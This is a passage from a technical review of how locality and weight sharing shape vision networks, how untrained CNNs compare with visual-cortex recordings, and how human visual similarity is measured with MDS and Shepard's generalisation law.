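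With these values, locality and weight sharing each reduce the number of images needed by a factor of at least 50. The lower bounds hold only for training methods that learn equally well from rotated versions of the data, as gradient descent from a random start does in a fully connected network. Some such restriction is needed because an unrestricted method could set most of the weights to zero and reproduce a CNN inside the fully connected network. The bounds therefore apply to an architecture together with a training method, and to a very simple kind of image, with a single signal and no relation between patches.

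### The two assumptions on photographs

Real photographs give a less even split. *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (Neyshabur, 2020) compares a CNN with a locally connected version, in which every position has its own weights, and a fully connected version. It makes this comparison for a shallow CNN with one convolutional layer and a deep one with eight. The table shows test accuracy in per cent after 4,000 epochs (passes through the training set). CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and SVHN consists of photographed house numbers.

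| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, convolutional | 87.1 | 62.5 | 93.4 |
| Shallow, locally connected | 85.9 | 62.0 | 94.0 |
| Shallow, fully connected | 78.6 | 51.4 | 91.8 |
| Deep, convolutional | 89.8 | 62.3 | 95.9 |
| Deep, locally connected | 86.1 | 55.7 | 95.9 |
| Deep, fully connected | 63.6 | 35.5 | 91.0 |

On CIFAR-10, removing weight sharing lowered accuracy by about 1 point in the shallow network and about 4 in the deep one. Removing locality as well lowered it by a further 7 points in the shallow network and 22 in the deep one. On house numbers, the shallow network was slightly better without weight sharing. Neyshabur concludes that most of the benefit of convolution comes from local connections. The theory of the moving signal doesn't predict this imbalance, but Neyshabur measured accuracy on a fixed set of images rather than the number of images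 needed. He also trained on altered copies of the images, which may have given the locally connected networks some practice with the same pattern in different places.

If locality mainly reduces the number of examples a network needs, its advantage should shrink as the training set grows. *MLP-Mixer* (2021) describes a network without convolution or attention that uses fully connected layers to mix information across patches of 16×16 or 32×32 pixels. The researchers trained Mixers and CNNs on between 3% and 100% of a proprietary set of 300 million images. On the smallest portion (about 9 million images), all the Mixers overfitted badly, and the CNNs less so. With more data, the larger Mixers improved faster than the CNNs, and the largest kept improving after the CNNs had levelled off. At that scale, the CNNs' built-in assumptions, which include locality, no longer helped and may have held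 them back.

### Shuffling the pixels

Another way to test for locality is to shuffle the pixels of every training and test image in the same random order and train the network from scratch.

Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, did this with a CNN modelled on Simonyan and Zisserman's and with a fully connected network made of that CNN's last layers. Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth More Than 16×16 Patches*, did the same with a base-sized vision transformer (ViT-B).

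| Network | Images | Accuracy, pixels in order | Accuracy, pixels shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | CIFAR-10 | 88.9% | 57.3% |
| Fully connected | CIFAR-10 | 59.3% | 59.3% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 82.8% | 57.6% |

The CNN's loss (32 points) and the transformer's (25) are not directly comparable because the datasets differ too much. *MLP-Mixer* compares two architectures on the same images. Shuffling all the pixels reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy by about 75% and the Mixer's by about 45%, even with 300 million training images. Shuffling only the order of the patches and the pixels inside each patch did not change the Mixer's accuracy but significantly reduced the ResNet's.

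On shuffled images, Ivan's CNN did slightly worse than the network with no assumptions about images. A small CNN whose filters reached further, with gaps of several pixels between their points, recovered part of the loss and scored 62%. Shuffling matters less when the task is easy. On handwritten digits, it lowered the CNN's accuracy by only 1.3 points, from 99.5% to 98.2%, because even a fully connected network classifies nearly all of them correctly.

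The CNN made similar mistakes on shuffled and ordinary pictures. It confused cats and dogs most often in both cases, and Ivan found an average correlation of 0.87 between the two patterns of answers for each class, although including the correct answers raises that figure. Shuffling had removed any useful neighbourhood structure, so the persistent cat–dog confusion suggests that some of what a CNN treats as similar comes from the images and labels.

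The transformer's accuracy fell slowly at first, then sharply, as Nguyen and colleagues swapped pairs of pixels. A 224×224 image has 25,088 such pairs. ViT-B still reached 80.5% after 10,000 swaps and 77.5% after 20,000, but only 57.6% after 25,000. After 20,000 swaps, about a fifth of the pixels are still in place, or roughly 50 of the 256 in each patch, which is probably enough for a coarse version of the patch. Removing the position embeddings, which encode where each patch lies, had a much smaller effect, reducing accuracy from 82.8% to 81.2%. Most of a ViT's locality therefore comes from its patches.

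Shuffling hurts much more than the other method of removing locality that Nguyen and colleagues tried. They hypothesize that this is because shuffling also makes weight sharing useless. Suppose a filter compares each pixel with the one on its left. In an ordinary photograph, this detects vertical edges wherever they occur. In a shuffled one, the "pixel on the left" may come from 90 pixels away at one position and from three pixels above at another, so what the filter learns in one place does not carry over to the next. The first layer of a ViT has the same problem because it applies the same weights to every patch.

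### One token for each pixel

The other method is to drop the patches. A ViT normally turns each patch into a vector called a token, but Nguyen and colleagues made each pixel a token. The model still applies the same weights to every token, so it keeps weight sharing. Its position markers start out uninformative, as in the original ViT, so it has no built-in locality. Because the computation is heavy, they used the 32×32 images of CIFAR-100 and a version of ImageNet reduced to 28×28 pixels. They compared the model with the same transformer using 2×2 patches.

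| Model size | Images | 2×2 patches | Single pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | CIFAR-100 | 83.6% | 85.1% |
| Small | CIFAR-100 | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Small | ImageNet, 28×28 | 72.9% | 74.1% |
| Base | ImageNet, 28×28 | 75.7% | 76.1% |
| Large | ImageNet, 28×28 | 75.6% | 76.9% |

The transformers without patches did better in every comparison, and also at estimating depth in photographs of rooms and telling flower species apart. The usual method of shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels, which could bring locality back in before the network starts, so the researchers also shrank the images by copying single pixels. The base model with 2×2 patches then dropped from 75.7% to 70.5%, while the one without patches dropped only from 76.1% to 75.6%.

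These results are good evidence that a network can learn to recognise objects without a built-in preference for nearby pixels, but weaker evidence that removing the preference is what raised accuracy. A 2×2 patch contains very little locality. Using single pixels instead gives the model four times as many tokens, and therefore sixteen times as many pairs to compare, so the models used different amounts of computation despite having equal numbers of layers and channels. The pixel-style model also did better in an image-generation experiment, but that result tells us less about locality because the input was a compressed version of the image in which each "pixel" already summarises an area of the original.

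The number of pairs is also why Nguyen and colleagues call locality useful but not necessary. When a 224×224 image is split into the usual 196 patches, self-attention compares about 38,000 pairs of tokens at each step. With one token per pixel, there are 50,176 tokens and 2.5 billion pairs, which is 65,536 times as many pairs. Patches make the computation practical but reduce accuracy somewhat. They are still the better choice for a fixed amount of computation. When the researchers held the number of tokens constant, a transformer with large patches on a large image easily beat one with single pixels on a tiny image, which contains too little information.

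Larger experiments have since supported the trend. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws in Patchification*, reduced the patch size on several tasks and architectures and found that accuracy kept improving down to single pixels. With 50,176 tokens per image, a base-sized model reached 84.6% on ImageNet. The computation required remains the obstacle, and *Pixel-Level Transformers in Remote Sensing* (2026) still describes training on tens of thousands of tokens per image as challenging.

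Both studies keep weight sharing. Nguyen and colleagues conclude from the shuffling experiment that removing locality and weight sharing together is not yet feasible. On CIFAR-100, a small dataset, the pixel transformer, which lacks locality, became unstable at the learning rate that suited the patch version, and training took 2,400 epochs.

### Local filters that emerge in training

A network without built-in locality may still learn it. In the first layers of the pixel transformer, attention tended to concentrate on small groups of pixels. These groups were not always near the pixel being processed, and in the very first layer some were far away, whereas a CNN's window is always centred on the position being processed.

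Neyshabur tried to make a fully connected network find local connections without telling it anything about images. His method, β-LASSO, adds a penalty on the size of every weight and then deletes small weights. At each step, with learning rate $\eta$ and penalty strength $\lambda$, the weights $\theta$ change by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(\nabla f(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta)\big),$$

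after which any weight smaller in size than $\beta\lambda$ becomes zero. The reasoning comes from the idea that a model with a shorter description should generalise better, and a network with few non-zero weights has a short description.

On CIFAR-10, training with β-LASSO raised the shallow fully connected network from 78.6% to 85.2%, close to the 85.9% of the locally connected version and the 87.1% of the CNN. Ordinary training produced dense filters in which neighbouring weights resembled each other, while β-LASSO produced filters confined to a small area, with gaps between the pixels they used. Neyshabur attributes the gaps to adjacent pixels being so alike that a second one adds little. After training with β-LASSO, the first layer had fewer non-zero weights than the locally connected network has.

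β-LASSO trains a fully connected network, which learns equally well if the pixels of every image are shuffled in the same way. Any locality it finds therefore comes from the statistics of the photographs combined with a general preference for few connections. Weight sharing did not emerge. Neyshabur's theoretical bound suggests that making weights equal improves generalisation only if the sharing follows a simple rule, and he left the search for such a rule to later work. Without locality or weight sharing built in, the network used 256 million weights and 4,000 epochs to reach an accuracy that CNNs had reached by about 2013.

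Which property of images produces the local filters? The obvious candidate is that neighbouring pixels vary together, but Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, found that this is not enough. They trained a fully connected network with 100 hidden units on artificial 28×28 images of two classes, which differed in how quickly the brightness varied from place to place. The images had sharp edges, and the statistics were the same at every position. The network learned to tell the classes apart with more than 98% accuracy, without any penalty on its weights. To measure how concentrated a unit's weights were, they used the inverse participation ratio,

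$$\mathrm{IPR}(w) = \frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\big(\sum_i w_i^2\big)^2},$$

which is 1 if all the weight is on one pixel and 1/784 if it spreads evenly over the image. About half of the units developed a high ratio, each responding to one small region. The other half formed wave patterns across the whole image.

Ingrosso and Goldt then replaced the images with Gaussian noise that had the same correlations between pairs of pixels but no sharp edges. The network's accuracy was only slightly lower, but no local filters appeared. Local filters depend on relations among more than two pixels, such as those that form an edge. With the original images, they formed only after a first phase of training in which the network used only the pairwise correlations.

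Unlike in Neyshabur's result, these units also developed something resembling weight sharing. In larger networks, the local filters covered the whole image, had similar shapes, and looked like those of a CNN trained on the same task. However, the images were artificial, and the statistics of real photographs are less uniform. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (2025) extends the explanation by deriving equations for how a single unit's weights change during training. The equations describe how the higher-order statistics drive the weights towards one region, and their predictions extended to networks with many units.

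### Guidance from an untrained CNN

Locality can also reach a fully connected network through another network's activations. Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues (2024), in *Training the Untrainable*, trained a "target" network to classify images and at the same time to match the similarity structure of a "guide" network, layer by layer. The guide's own weights never change. The training objective is

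$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \sum_{\text{layers}} \big(1 - \mathrm{CKA}\big),$$

where CKA (centred kernel alignment) is a close relative of RSA. It compares the two networks' tables of similarities for a batch of 256 images and equals 1 for a perfect match, so the target can use entirely different features from the guide's.

The guide can be a CNN with random weights. An untrained ResNet-18 includes the right label in its top five predictions on ImageNet 0.24% of the time, compared with 0.5% by chance. The table gives the same top-5 accuracy for two fully connected networks, one with 50 layers and one with three very wide layers.

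| Target network | No guide | Untrained ResNet-18 as guide | Trained ResNet-18 as guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep (50 layers) | 1.7% | 13.1% | 7.5% |
| Wide (3 layers) | 34.1% | 39.5% | 43.0% |

For the deep network the untrained guide was the better one. Subramaniam and colleagues suggest that a random network's similarity structure is easier to match, and they did find that the mismatch usually shrank faster with an untrained guide. Either way, the arrangement of images in a CNN before any training contains something useful for recognising objects. (Whether that arrangement also resembles activity in the visual cortex is a separate question.)

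The guide seems to matter mostly early in training. When the researchers removed it after 150 steps, the deep network still avoided the severe overfitting it otherwise showed from the start, so better starting weights might have the same effect. The researchers also guided one copy of the deep network with a ResNet-18 and another with a vision transformer. The two copies agreed on which images they got wrong about as much as their guides did, which suggests that each copy had learned something specific to its guide's architecture.

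Even with the accuracy gains, most of the gap to a trained ResNet-18, which reaches 89.2%, remains. The method also doesn't separate locality from the guide's other features. An untrained ResNet also has weight sharing, strides and shortcuts, which all affect which images it places close together. One comparison narrows the possibilities. A 50-layer CNN without shortcuts gained nothing from an untrained ResNet-50, which differs only in having shortcuts (68.2% with the guide and 70.0% without). Subramaniam and colleagues take this to mean that the two networks already share the same prior. If so, what an untrained ResNet passes on to a fully connected network probably comes from its convolutional layers.

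## Untrained convolutional networks and the visual cortex

Even before training, a CNN places some images closer together than others. The guidance experiments showed that this arrangement can help another network learn, and researchers have compared it with activity in the brain. An untrained network has learned nothing from images, so any resemblance to brain activity must come from its architecture, its random starting weights or the method of comparison.

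The relevant brain areas lie along the ventral stream, the pathway through the visual cortex that supports object recognition. It begins at the primary visual cortex (V1), where neurons respond to edges in small patches of the visual field, and runs through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where neurons respond to objects even when their position and size change. The data come from electrodes in monkeys or from human functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels.

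### Fitted predictions and raw distances

RSA uses the network's distances without reweighting its features. The more common method, an encoding model, fits a weighted sum of the network's features to each neuron's or voxel's responses to some of the images, then predicts its responses to the rest. The weights of this sum are always fitted to brain data, even when the network is untrained. The model's score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses.

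The two methods can disagree. Suppose a network has one feature for stripes and one for animals, and its values are (10, 1) for a cat, (0, 1) for a dog and (10, 0) for a striped cushion. The cat is 1 away from the cushion and 10 away from the dog. An encoding model can still perfectly predict a voxel that responds only to animals, by giving stripes a weight of 0 and animals a weight of 1. A high encoding score therefore means that the features contain the information needed to predict the voxel, but that information may have very little effect on the network's distances between images.

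### Widening a random network

Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner of Johns Hopkins University made the best-known case for architecture in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (2025). According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, they built untrained fully connected networks, vision transformers and CNNs, and increased the number of random features in the last layer by orders of magnitude. They fitted linear mappings from these features to recordings from macaque areas V4 and IT, and to the fMRI responses of eight people to thousands of photographs in the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD).

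Fully connected networks and transformers improved a little with width, but CNNs improved far more. In monkey IT, some of the widest untrained CNNs did about as well as AlexNet, the CNN behind the 2012 ImageNet breakthrough, after its usual training. In people, the best untrained CNNs came close to trained AlexNet in early visual cortex and reached about 70% of its score in higher areas. Fully connected networks and transformers stayed well behind the CNNs even with the same number of features.

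Kazemian and colleagues then altered the CNNs in two ways. Permuting the pixels, so that each filter sampled scattered points, lowered the scores and reduced the benefit of width. Removing ReLU, the nonlinear step that replaces negative values with zero, lowered the scores sharply and eliminated the benefit of width. Width stops helping because a 3×3 filter on a colour image takes in only 27 numbers. Without a nonlinear step, a layer with 10,000 such filters still produces only 27 independent values at each position, and the rest are mixtures of those. With ReLU, each new random filter can add something that the others do not provide, and the fitted mapping can select among them.

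The permutation result is harder to interpret. As the earlier shuffling experiments showed, scattering the pixels also makes weight sharing useless, so the drop cannot be attributed to the loss of locality alone. The successful CNNs also combined pooling with a growing number of channels, and their advantage over the other architectures comes from all of these features together.

AlexNet is an old and fairly small network, and matching it does not mean reaching the noise ceiling. When Kazemian and colleagues trained a simple classifier to name scenes from the features of their best untrained CNN, it did far worse than one based on trained AlexNet. They suggest that development might prune and refine a very rich starting point, and do not claim that the cortex is a bank of random features. Wang and Ponce (2025), in *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, likewise conclude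 only that structure can help to explain the alignment.

### Early and late visual areas

Convolutional networks of ordinary width with random weights predict responses well in early visual cortex and poorly in later areas. Replacing the trained weights of Simonyan and Zisserman's 16-layer network with random ones lowers the correlation of an encoding model based on it by only 0.009 in macaque V1 and about 0.01 in human V1. The drop is 0.132 in macaque IT, and 0.138 and 0.176 in VO1 and VO2, two human areas further along the ventral stream. During training on ImageNet, the network's accuracy in predicting V1 falls after the first epoch and recovers only once training has converged, whereas its accuracy in predicting IT mostly rises throughout.

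Some random networks score poorly even at V1. Among small CNNs with random filters, those with ReLU come close to their trained versions, while those with smoother activation functions and average pooling do not. The difference seems to be the complexity of the function the network computes. One can estimate it by fitting polynomials to the network's output along straight lines through the space of possible images, since a more complex output needs higher-order terms. This complexity accounts for 86% of the variation in scores at macaque V1, across random and trained networks, but only 63% at IT. There, trained networks score much higher than random ones of similar complexity, so the particular weights matter.

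Similarly, on images of handwritten digits filled with patches of texture, random ReLU networks identify the texture almost as well as trained ones but are much worse at naming the digit. The architecture alone seems to provide a similarity space that is usable for surfaces but poor for objects.

Kazemian and colleagues' widest networks are a partial exception to this pattern, especially in monkey IT. Width may be the reason, because the small random CNNs had at most 256 channels in their last layer, which left far fewer features for the fitted mapping.

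Older comparisons were also mixed. Truzzi and Cusack (2020) reported that an untrained variant of AlexNet matched representations in human IT better than trained versions did. In *How well do deep neural networks … characterize the mouse visual system?*, which tested networks built for object recognition, random weights predicted neurons in four mouse visual areas as well as trained ones did. But in *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures* (2018), random weights fit V2 responses to textures worse than trained ones did. In *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021) compared 14 CNNs with human fMRI and found that, even after training, the networks captured lower-level but not higher-level visual representations.

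### Does training make a network less like V1?

*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) reports that an untrained network matched V1 better than a trained one. Leutenegger trained a CNN with three convolutional layers on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, then used RSA to compare the trained and untrained networks with fMRI from three people who had viewed 720 photographs of objects. At V1, the rank correlation was 0.053 for the untrained network and 0.022 for the trained one. At LOC, a human area that responds to objects, the trained network scored higher, with 0.008 against −0.003.

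These correlations are tiny, but so is the noise ceiling. Each photograph appeared only once, and the lower estimate of the ceiling at V1 is 0.051. The untrained network reaches this estimate, but *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (Leutenegger, 2026) reports that each image's average brightness alone scores 0.054. On these data, a network could look as much like V1 as the untrained CNN does by registering little more than how bright each picture is.

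The untrained network's lead also depends on input size. The CNN learned from images 32 pixels wide, but the comparison used photographs 224 pixels wide. The lead disappears at 32 pixels (−0.001) and grows steadily to 0.030 at 224 pixels, mostly because the trained network's score falls. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, 2026) tracked the match with V1 through training and concluded that some learning rules preserve it better than others. Leutenegger later withdrew that conclusion after finding that a software bug had produced it.

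Leutenegger (2026) showed in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* that the remaining effect depended largely on how the fMRI data were prepared. Some voxels respond more strongly than others to every image, and this shared profile can dominate a correlation distance. Suppose three voxels share the profile (3, 0, −3), one image adds (1, −2, 1) to it, and a second image adds the exact opposite. The measured patterns are (4, −2, −2) and (2, 2, −4), which have a correlation of 0.5 and therefore a distance of 0.5. Subtracting the shared profile leaves two opposite patterns and a distance of 2, the largest possible. If the profile is left in and both images evoke it twice as strongly, the distance shrinks to 0.15. Without the subtraction, two images that both evoke a strong response therefore have similar measured patterns, whatever else differs between them.

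V1 responds more strongly to images with higher contrast. The dissimilarities of an untrained CNN also depend heavily on response strength, more than those of a trained CNN do, which creates an apparent match with V1. The table gives the untrained network's lead over the trained one in matching V1 under three ways of rescaling each voxel's responses. THINGS is the dataset with 720 photographs.

| Dataset | No rescaling | Rescaled over all trials | Rescaled within each session |
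|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS, 3 people | +0.100 | +0.030 | +0.005 |
| NSD, 8 people | +0.116 | −0.012 | −0.012 |

Rescaling over all trials did not remove the shared profile from the THINGS data because all 720 photographs appeared in one session, which had its own profile. In NSD, the photographs were spread over 30 sessions. When Leutenegger removed the effect of response strength from both sets of dissimilarities, the lead in NSD fell from 0.116 to −0.009.

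Encoding models don't have this problem, because they fit a separate constant for every voxel. With one such model, the trained network scored higher than the untrained one at V1 in both datasets, at every level of spatial detail. In NSD, with features averaged over a 4×4 grid, the trained network scored 0.395 and the untrained one 0.342, but brightness and local contrast alone scored higher than both, at 0.417. Six ImageNet architectures, including AlexNet, two ResNets and a vision transformer, also matched V1 better after training than before under NSD's standard rescaling.

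With Euclidean instead of correlation distance, the untrained network still has a small, unexplained lead of 0.023 in THINGS, though not in NSD. The lead remains however the voxels are rescaled. The later analysis also has weaknesses, since 24 of its 88 predictions failed and it includes only 11 people. But the claim that training makes networks less like V1 now has little support. The encoding results and the findings from larger networks are both consistent with the more modest claim that a random CNN can match V1 almost as well as a trained one.

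### How much architecture matters after training

An architecture could give a network an advantage in predicting brain responses that disappears with training. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine architectures on fMRI responses to 62 object images. After training on a task and fitting to the brain data, all nine predicted human IT well. Conwell and colleagues extended the comparison to 224 networks and again found that architecture made little difference after training.

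Surveys like that one use networks that other people trained, in different ways and on different images. To separate these factors, Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks, varying the architecture, size and number of training images. They scored each network on how well it predicted monkey recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT, and on how closely its pattern of confusions between objects matched that of primates.

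Two families of convolutional networks, ResNets and EfficientNets, matched the recordings fairly well before any training. Vision transformers started lower and needed more data to improve, but with enough data the scores of the different families converged. ConvNeXt is also convolutional but behaved like the transformers, so convolution alone does not guarantee a good score before training.

The choice of training images also mattered. Training on handwritten digits barely changed the scores, and training only on pictures of places helped less than training on varied objects. Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that extra computation is best used mostly for training on more images, with a smaller share for larger networks.

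Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, offer an explanation for the convergence. They examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different architectures, tasks and training data, and found that many networks learn the same ones. These shared dimensions also matched human fMRI data best. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of them hardly changed its representational similarity to the brain. These results are good evidence that natural images lead different learners to similar solutions. They also show that a high brain-similarity score can leave most of what a network represents untested.

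Scale has a similar effect outside CNNs. DINOv3 is a family of vision transformers trained without labels. Model size, amount of training and image type each affect how similar these models are to the brain, and the largest models trained on the most human-centred images are the most similar. The models match early sensory areas first and need much more training to match the prefrontal cortex.

Architecture can still matter a great deal if researchers choose it to match the brain. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* describes an evolutionary search that selected CNN architectures for how well they matched the brain. With random weights, the selected networks matched it better than trained classifiers did, on both regression and RSA. Although the weights were untrained, using brain data to choose the architecture is also a form of fitting.

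### Where the cortex differs from a convolution

The cortex has no known mechanism for weight sharing. Each neuron has its own synapses, and a change in one synapse is not copied to neurons that respond to other parts of the visual field. Neurons in different places may still learn similar filters, since edges occur everywhere. xcorr's *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?* (2021) therefore describes weight sharing and feature maps as crude approximations of how the cortex is laid out.

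A brain might approximate weight sharing without copying weights between synapses. *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks* trains locally connected networks, with occasional pauses for a sleep-like phase that makes the weights at different positions more alike. With this phase, the networks nearly matched CNNs on ImageNet and fitted recordings from the ventral stream better than without it. Approximate sharing may be enough for both recognition and similarity to the cortex.

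Another difference is that the cortex doesn't treat all positions alike. Sampling grows coarser with distance from the fovea, and V1 devotes far more surface to the centre of gaze. A common idealisation, which breaks down close to the centre, is that position on the cortical surface follows the logarithm of the distance from the point of gaze. An object that moves from 2 to 3 degrees away then shifts by ln(3/2), or about 0.41 units on the cortex, while one that moves from 10 to 11 degrees shifts by only 0.10. Doubling the size of the picture around the point of gaze, by contrast, shifts everything by the same 0.69 units. A filter shared across such a surface would therefore be equivariant to enlargement of the image rather than to shifts.

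V1 neurons also influence one another in ways that ordinary CNN layers leave out. Pogoncheff, Granley and Beyeler (2023), in *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture*, argue that even the best models of V1 fail to explain properties that come from its circuitry. They explained V1 activity more fully by adding several mechanisms from this circuitry to CNNs, including centre-surround antagonism, in which stimulation around a neuron's preferred spot reduces its response.

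### Neural responses and human judgments

A network that predicts neurons well need not predict what people judge to be similar. Gokce and Schrimpf's results show the two coming apart. Their fitted curves give the score $S$ as a function of training computation $C$, in units of $10^{13}$ operations, where a score of 1 is the best possible:

$$S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16}, \qquad S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}.$$

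Raising the computation from $10^{19}$ to $10^{21}$ operations lifts the neural score from about 0.42 to 0.45, close to its limit of 0.48. The behavioural score rises from about 0.39 to 0.54 and continues to rise with more computation. According to the curves, a network can become much more like a primate in its mistakes while hardly improving as a model of the neurons. But the behavioural curve approaches 1 very slowly. Halving the remaining distance takes roughly 100,000 times as much computation, so the prediction of perfect behaviour is a long extrapolation. The behavioural score also measures how objects are confused with one another, which is a different task from rating how alike two pictures look.

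Untrained networks show the opposite pattern, with good neural scores but poor recognition. Their fitted mappings can pick out a weak but useful feature, like the animal feature in the cat and cushion example, while the raw distances still depend mainly on the stripes.

Even an untrained network, however, somewhat resembles people in closure, the tendency to see a complete shape in the broken pieces of its outline. *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (2019) found a weak version of this effect in a network with random weights. Training on natural images strengthened it, and the effect peaked after about 20 passes through the training set, a sixth of the number the network needed to reach its full accuracy. Training on white noise or shuffled pixels prevented the effect.

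## How human visual similarity is measured and what structure it has

Researchers can compute the distance between two images in a network directly from its activations, but for people they have to infer it from behaviour, and the result can depend on the task.

### Collecting the judgments

The most direct way to measure visual similarity is to ask people to rate how similar two pictures are. Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, analysed ratings from 0 (not similar at all) to 10 (very similar) for 120 photographs each of animals, fruits and vegetables. Each set contains 7,140 pairs, with about ten ratings per pair. The number of ratings needed rises with the square of the number of images. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, reused ratings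 of 360 photographs of rocks, and most of the 64,620 pairs had only one or two ratings. The method also assumes that a 7 means the same thing to different people, and to the same person an hour later.

Arranging images on a surface is faster, because each move changes many distances at once. In *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013) had 16 people drag 96 photographs of objects around a screen, placing similar objects close together. One arrangement of all 96 gives 4,560 distances. But no more than three points on a flat screen can all be equally far apart, so a person cannot correctly place four objects that seem equally unrelated. Mur and colleagues therefore had each person arrange smaller subsets next, chosen for that person as the task went on, and combined the rescaled distances.

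In the odd-one-out task, people see three images and pick the one that fits least. The similarity of two images is the probability that people pick the third image as the odd one out, averaged over many third images. This avoids rating scales, but it relies on the average over third images being meaningful, and the number of possible triplets grows with the cube of the number of images.

The remaining two tasks use errors to measure similarity. In an identification task, researchers count how often people mistake one item for another. In a same-or-different task, people only judge whether two items are identical, so a preference for certain names can't distort the results. Both tasks assume that people confuse similar items more often, and both need viewing conditions poor enough to cause errors. For example, in an experiment reported in *Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977), 32 people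 compared block letters that appeared on a noisy background for about a thousandth of a second each.

### From judgments to a map

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) turns a table of dissimilarities into positions on a map. Suppose people judge how different a striped cat, a plain cat, a striped cushion and a plain cushion look from one another. The dissimilarities below are invented, and the last two columns show the distances on the best-fitting line and on a flat map.

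| Pair | Judged dissimilarity | On a line | On a flat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped cat, plain cat | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Striped cushion, plain cushion | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Striped cat, striped cushion | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Plain cat, plain cushion | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Striped cat, plain cushion | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Plain cat, striped cushion | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The algorithm starts from some arrangement of points, compares the distances between them with the judgments, and moves the points to reduce the mismatch, called stress, until it stops falling. In non-metric MDS, the more common version in this field, the distances only need to be in the same order as the judgments. Here, no arrangement on a line can match that order. On the best line, the plain cat and the striped cushion are closer together than two pairs that people judged more alike.

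On a flat map, the four items fit perfectly as the corners of a 3 by 4 rectangle. One direction separates striped from plain and the other separates cats from cushions. The algorithm does not supply these labels. A researcher has to interpret the map, and may need to turn the axes first, since rotating the map leaves every distance unchanged.

The researcher also chooses the number of dimensions. Adding dimensions improves the fit, so researchers usually stop when the stress is low enough. Marjieh and colleagues used four, the smallest number that brought the stress below 0.2 for all their image sets. For the rocks, earlier researchers had chosen eight, which fitted well and were easy to interpret. Seven correspond to properties such as lightness, grain size and shininess, and the eighth seems to involve shape.

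### Shepard's law

Once a map exists, one can ask how quickly similarity falls with distance. Shepard (1987), in *Toward a universal law of generalization for psychological science*, studied generalisation, the tendency to respond to a new thing as one has learned to respond to an old one. He found that its probability falls approximately exponentially with psychological distance $d$:

$$g(d) = e^{-d/\mu}.$$

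Here $\mu$ sets how quickly generalisation fades. If $\mu = 2$, the probability is 0.61 at a distance of 1, 0.37 at 2 and 0.14 at 4.

Shepard and Kannappan explain the reasoning behind the curve in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*. An animal eats a berry and falls ill. Other things of the same kind will also be poisonous, and they occupy some region of psychological space. The animal doesn't know how large the region is or where in it the berry lies, so it has to average over the possibilities.

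The calculation is short in one dimension. If the region has length $s$, a second berry at distance $d$ lies inside it with probability $(s-d)/s$, or 0 if $s$ is less than $d$. Suppose regions of length $s$ occur with probability density $p(s) = e^{-s/\mu}/\mu$, which assumes nothing about their size beyond the average $\mu$. Long regions are more likely to include the first berry, in proportion to their length, so the density becomes $s\,p(s)/\mu$. Averaging gives

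$$g(d) = \int_d^\infty \frac{s-d}{s}\cdot\frac{s\,p(s)}{\mu}\,ds = e^{-d/\mu}.$$

Other reasonable assumptions about the sizes of regions give curves that are nearly exponential.

The law also covers how differences on several dimensions combine. Shepard found that straight-line distance works best for dimensions that people perceive as a whole, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour. For dimensions that people can easily attend to separately, such as size and tilt, the distance is the sum of the differences. Under this second rule, the striped cat and the plain cushion would be 3 + 4 = 7 apart instead of 5.

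Most early tests used small sets of simple stimuli such as geometric shapes, colours and Morse code signals. Marjieh and colleagues tested the law on photographs, using 214,200 similarity ratings. The table shows how much of the variation in similarity each type of curve explained.

| Photographs | Exponential | Parabola | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 85% | 85% | 78% |
| Fruits | 58% | 56% | 44% |
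| Vegetables | 65% | 63% | 51% |

The exponential curve fits clearly better than the straight line but only slightly better than the parabola, which has the same number of free parameters. The data therefore support a curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens, but provide less evidence about whether it is exactly exponential. The distances come from the same ratings the curve is fitted to, so the fit tests only the shape of the relation.

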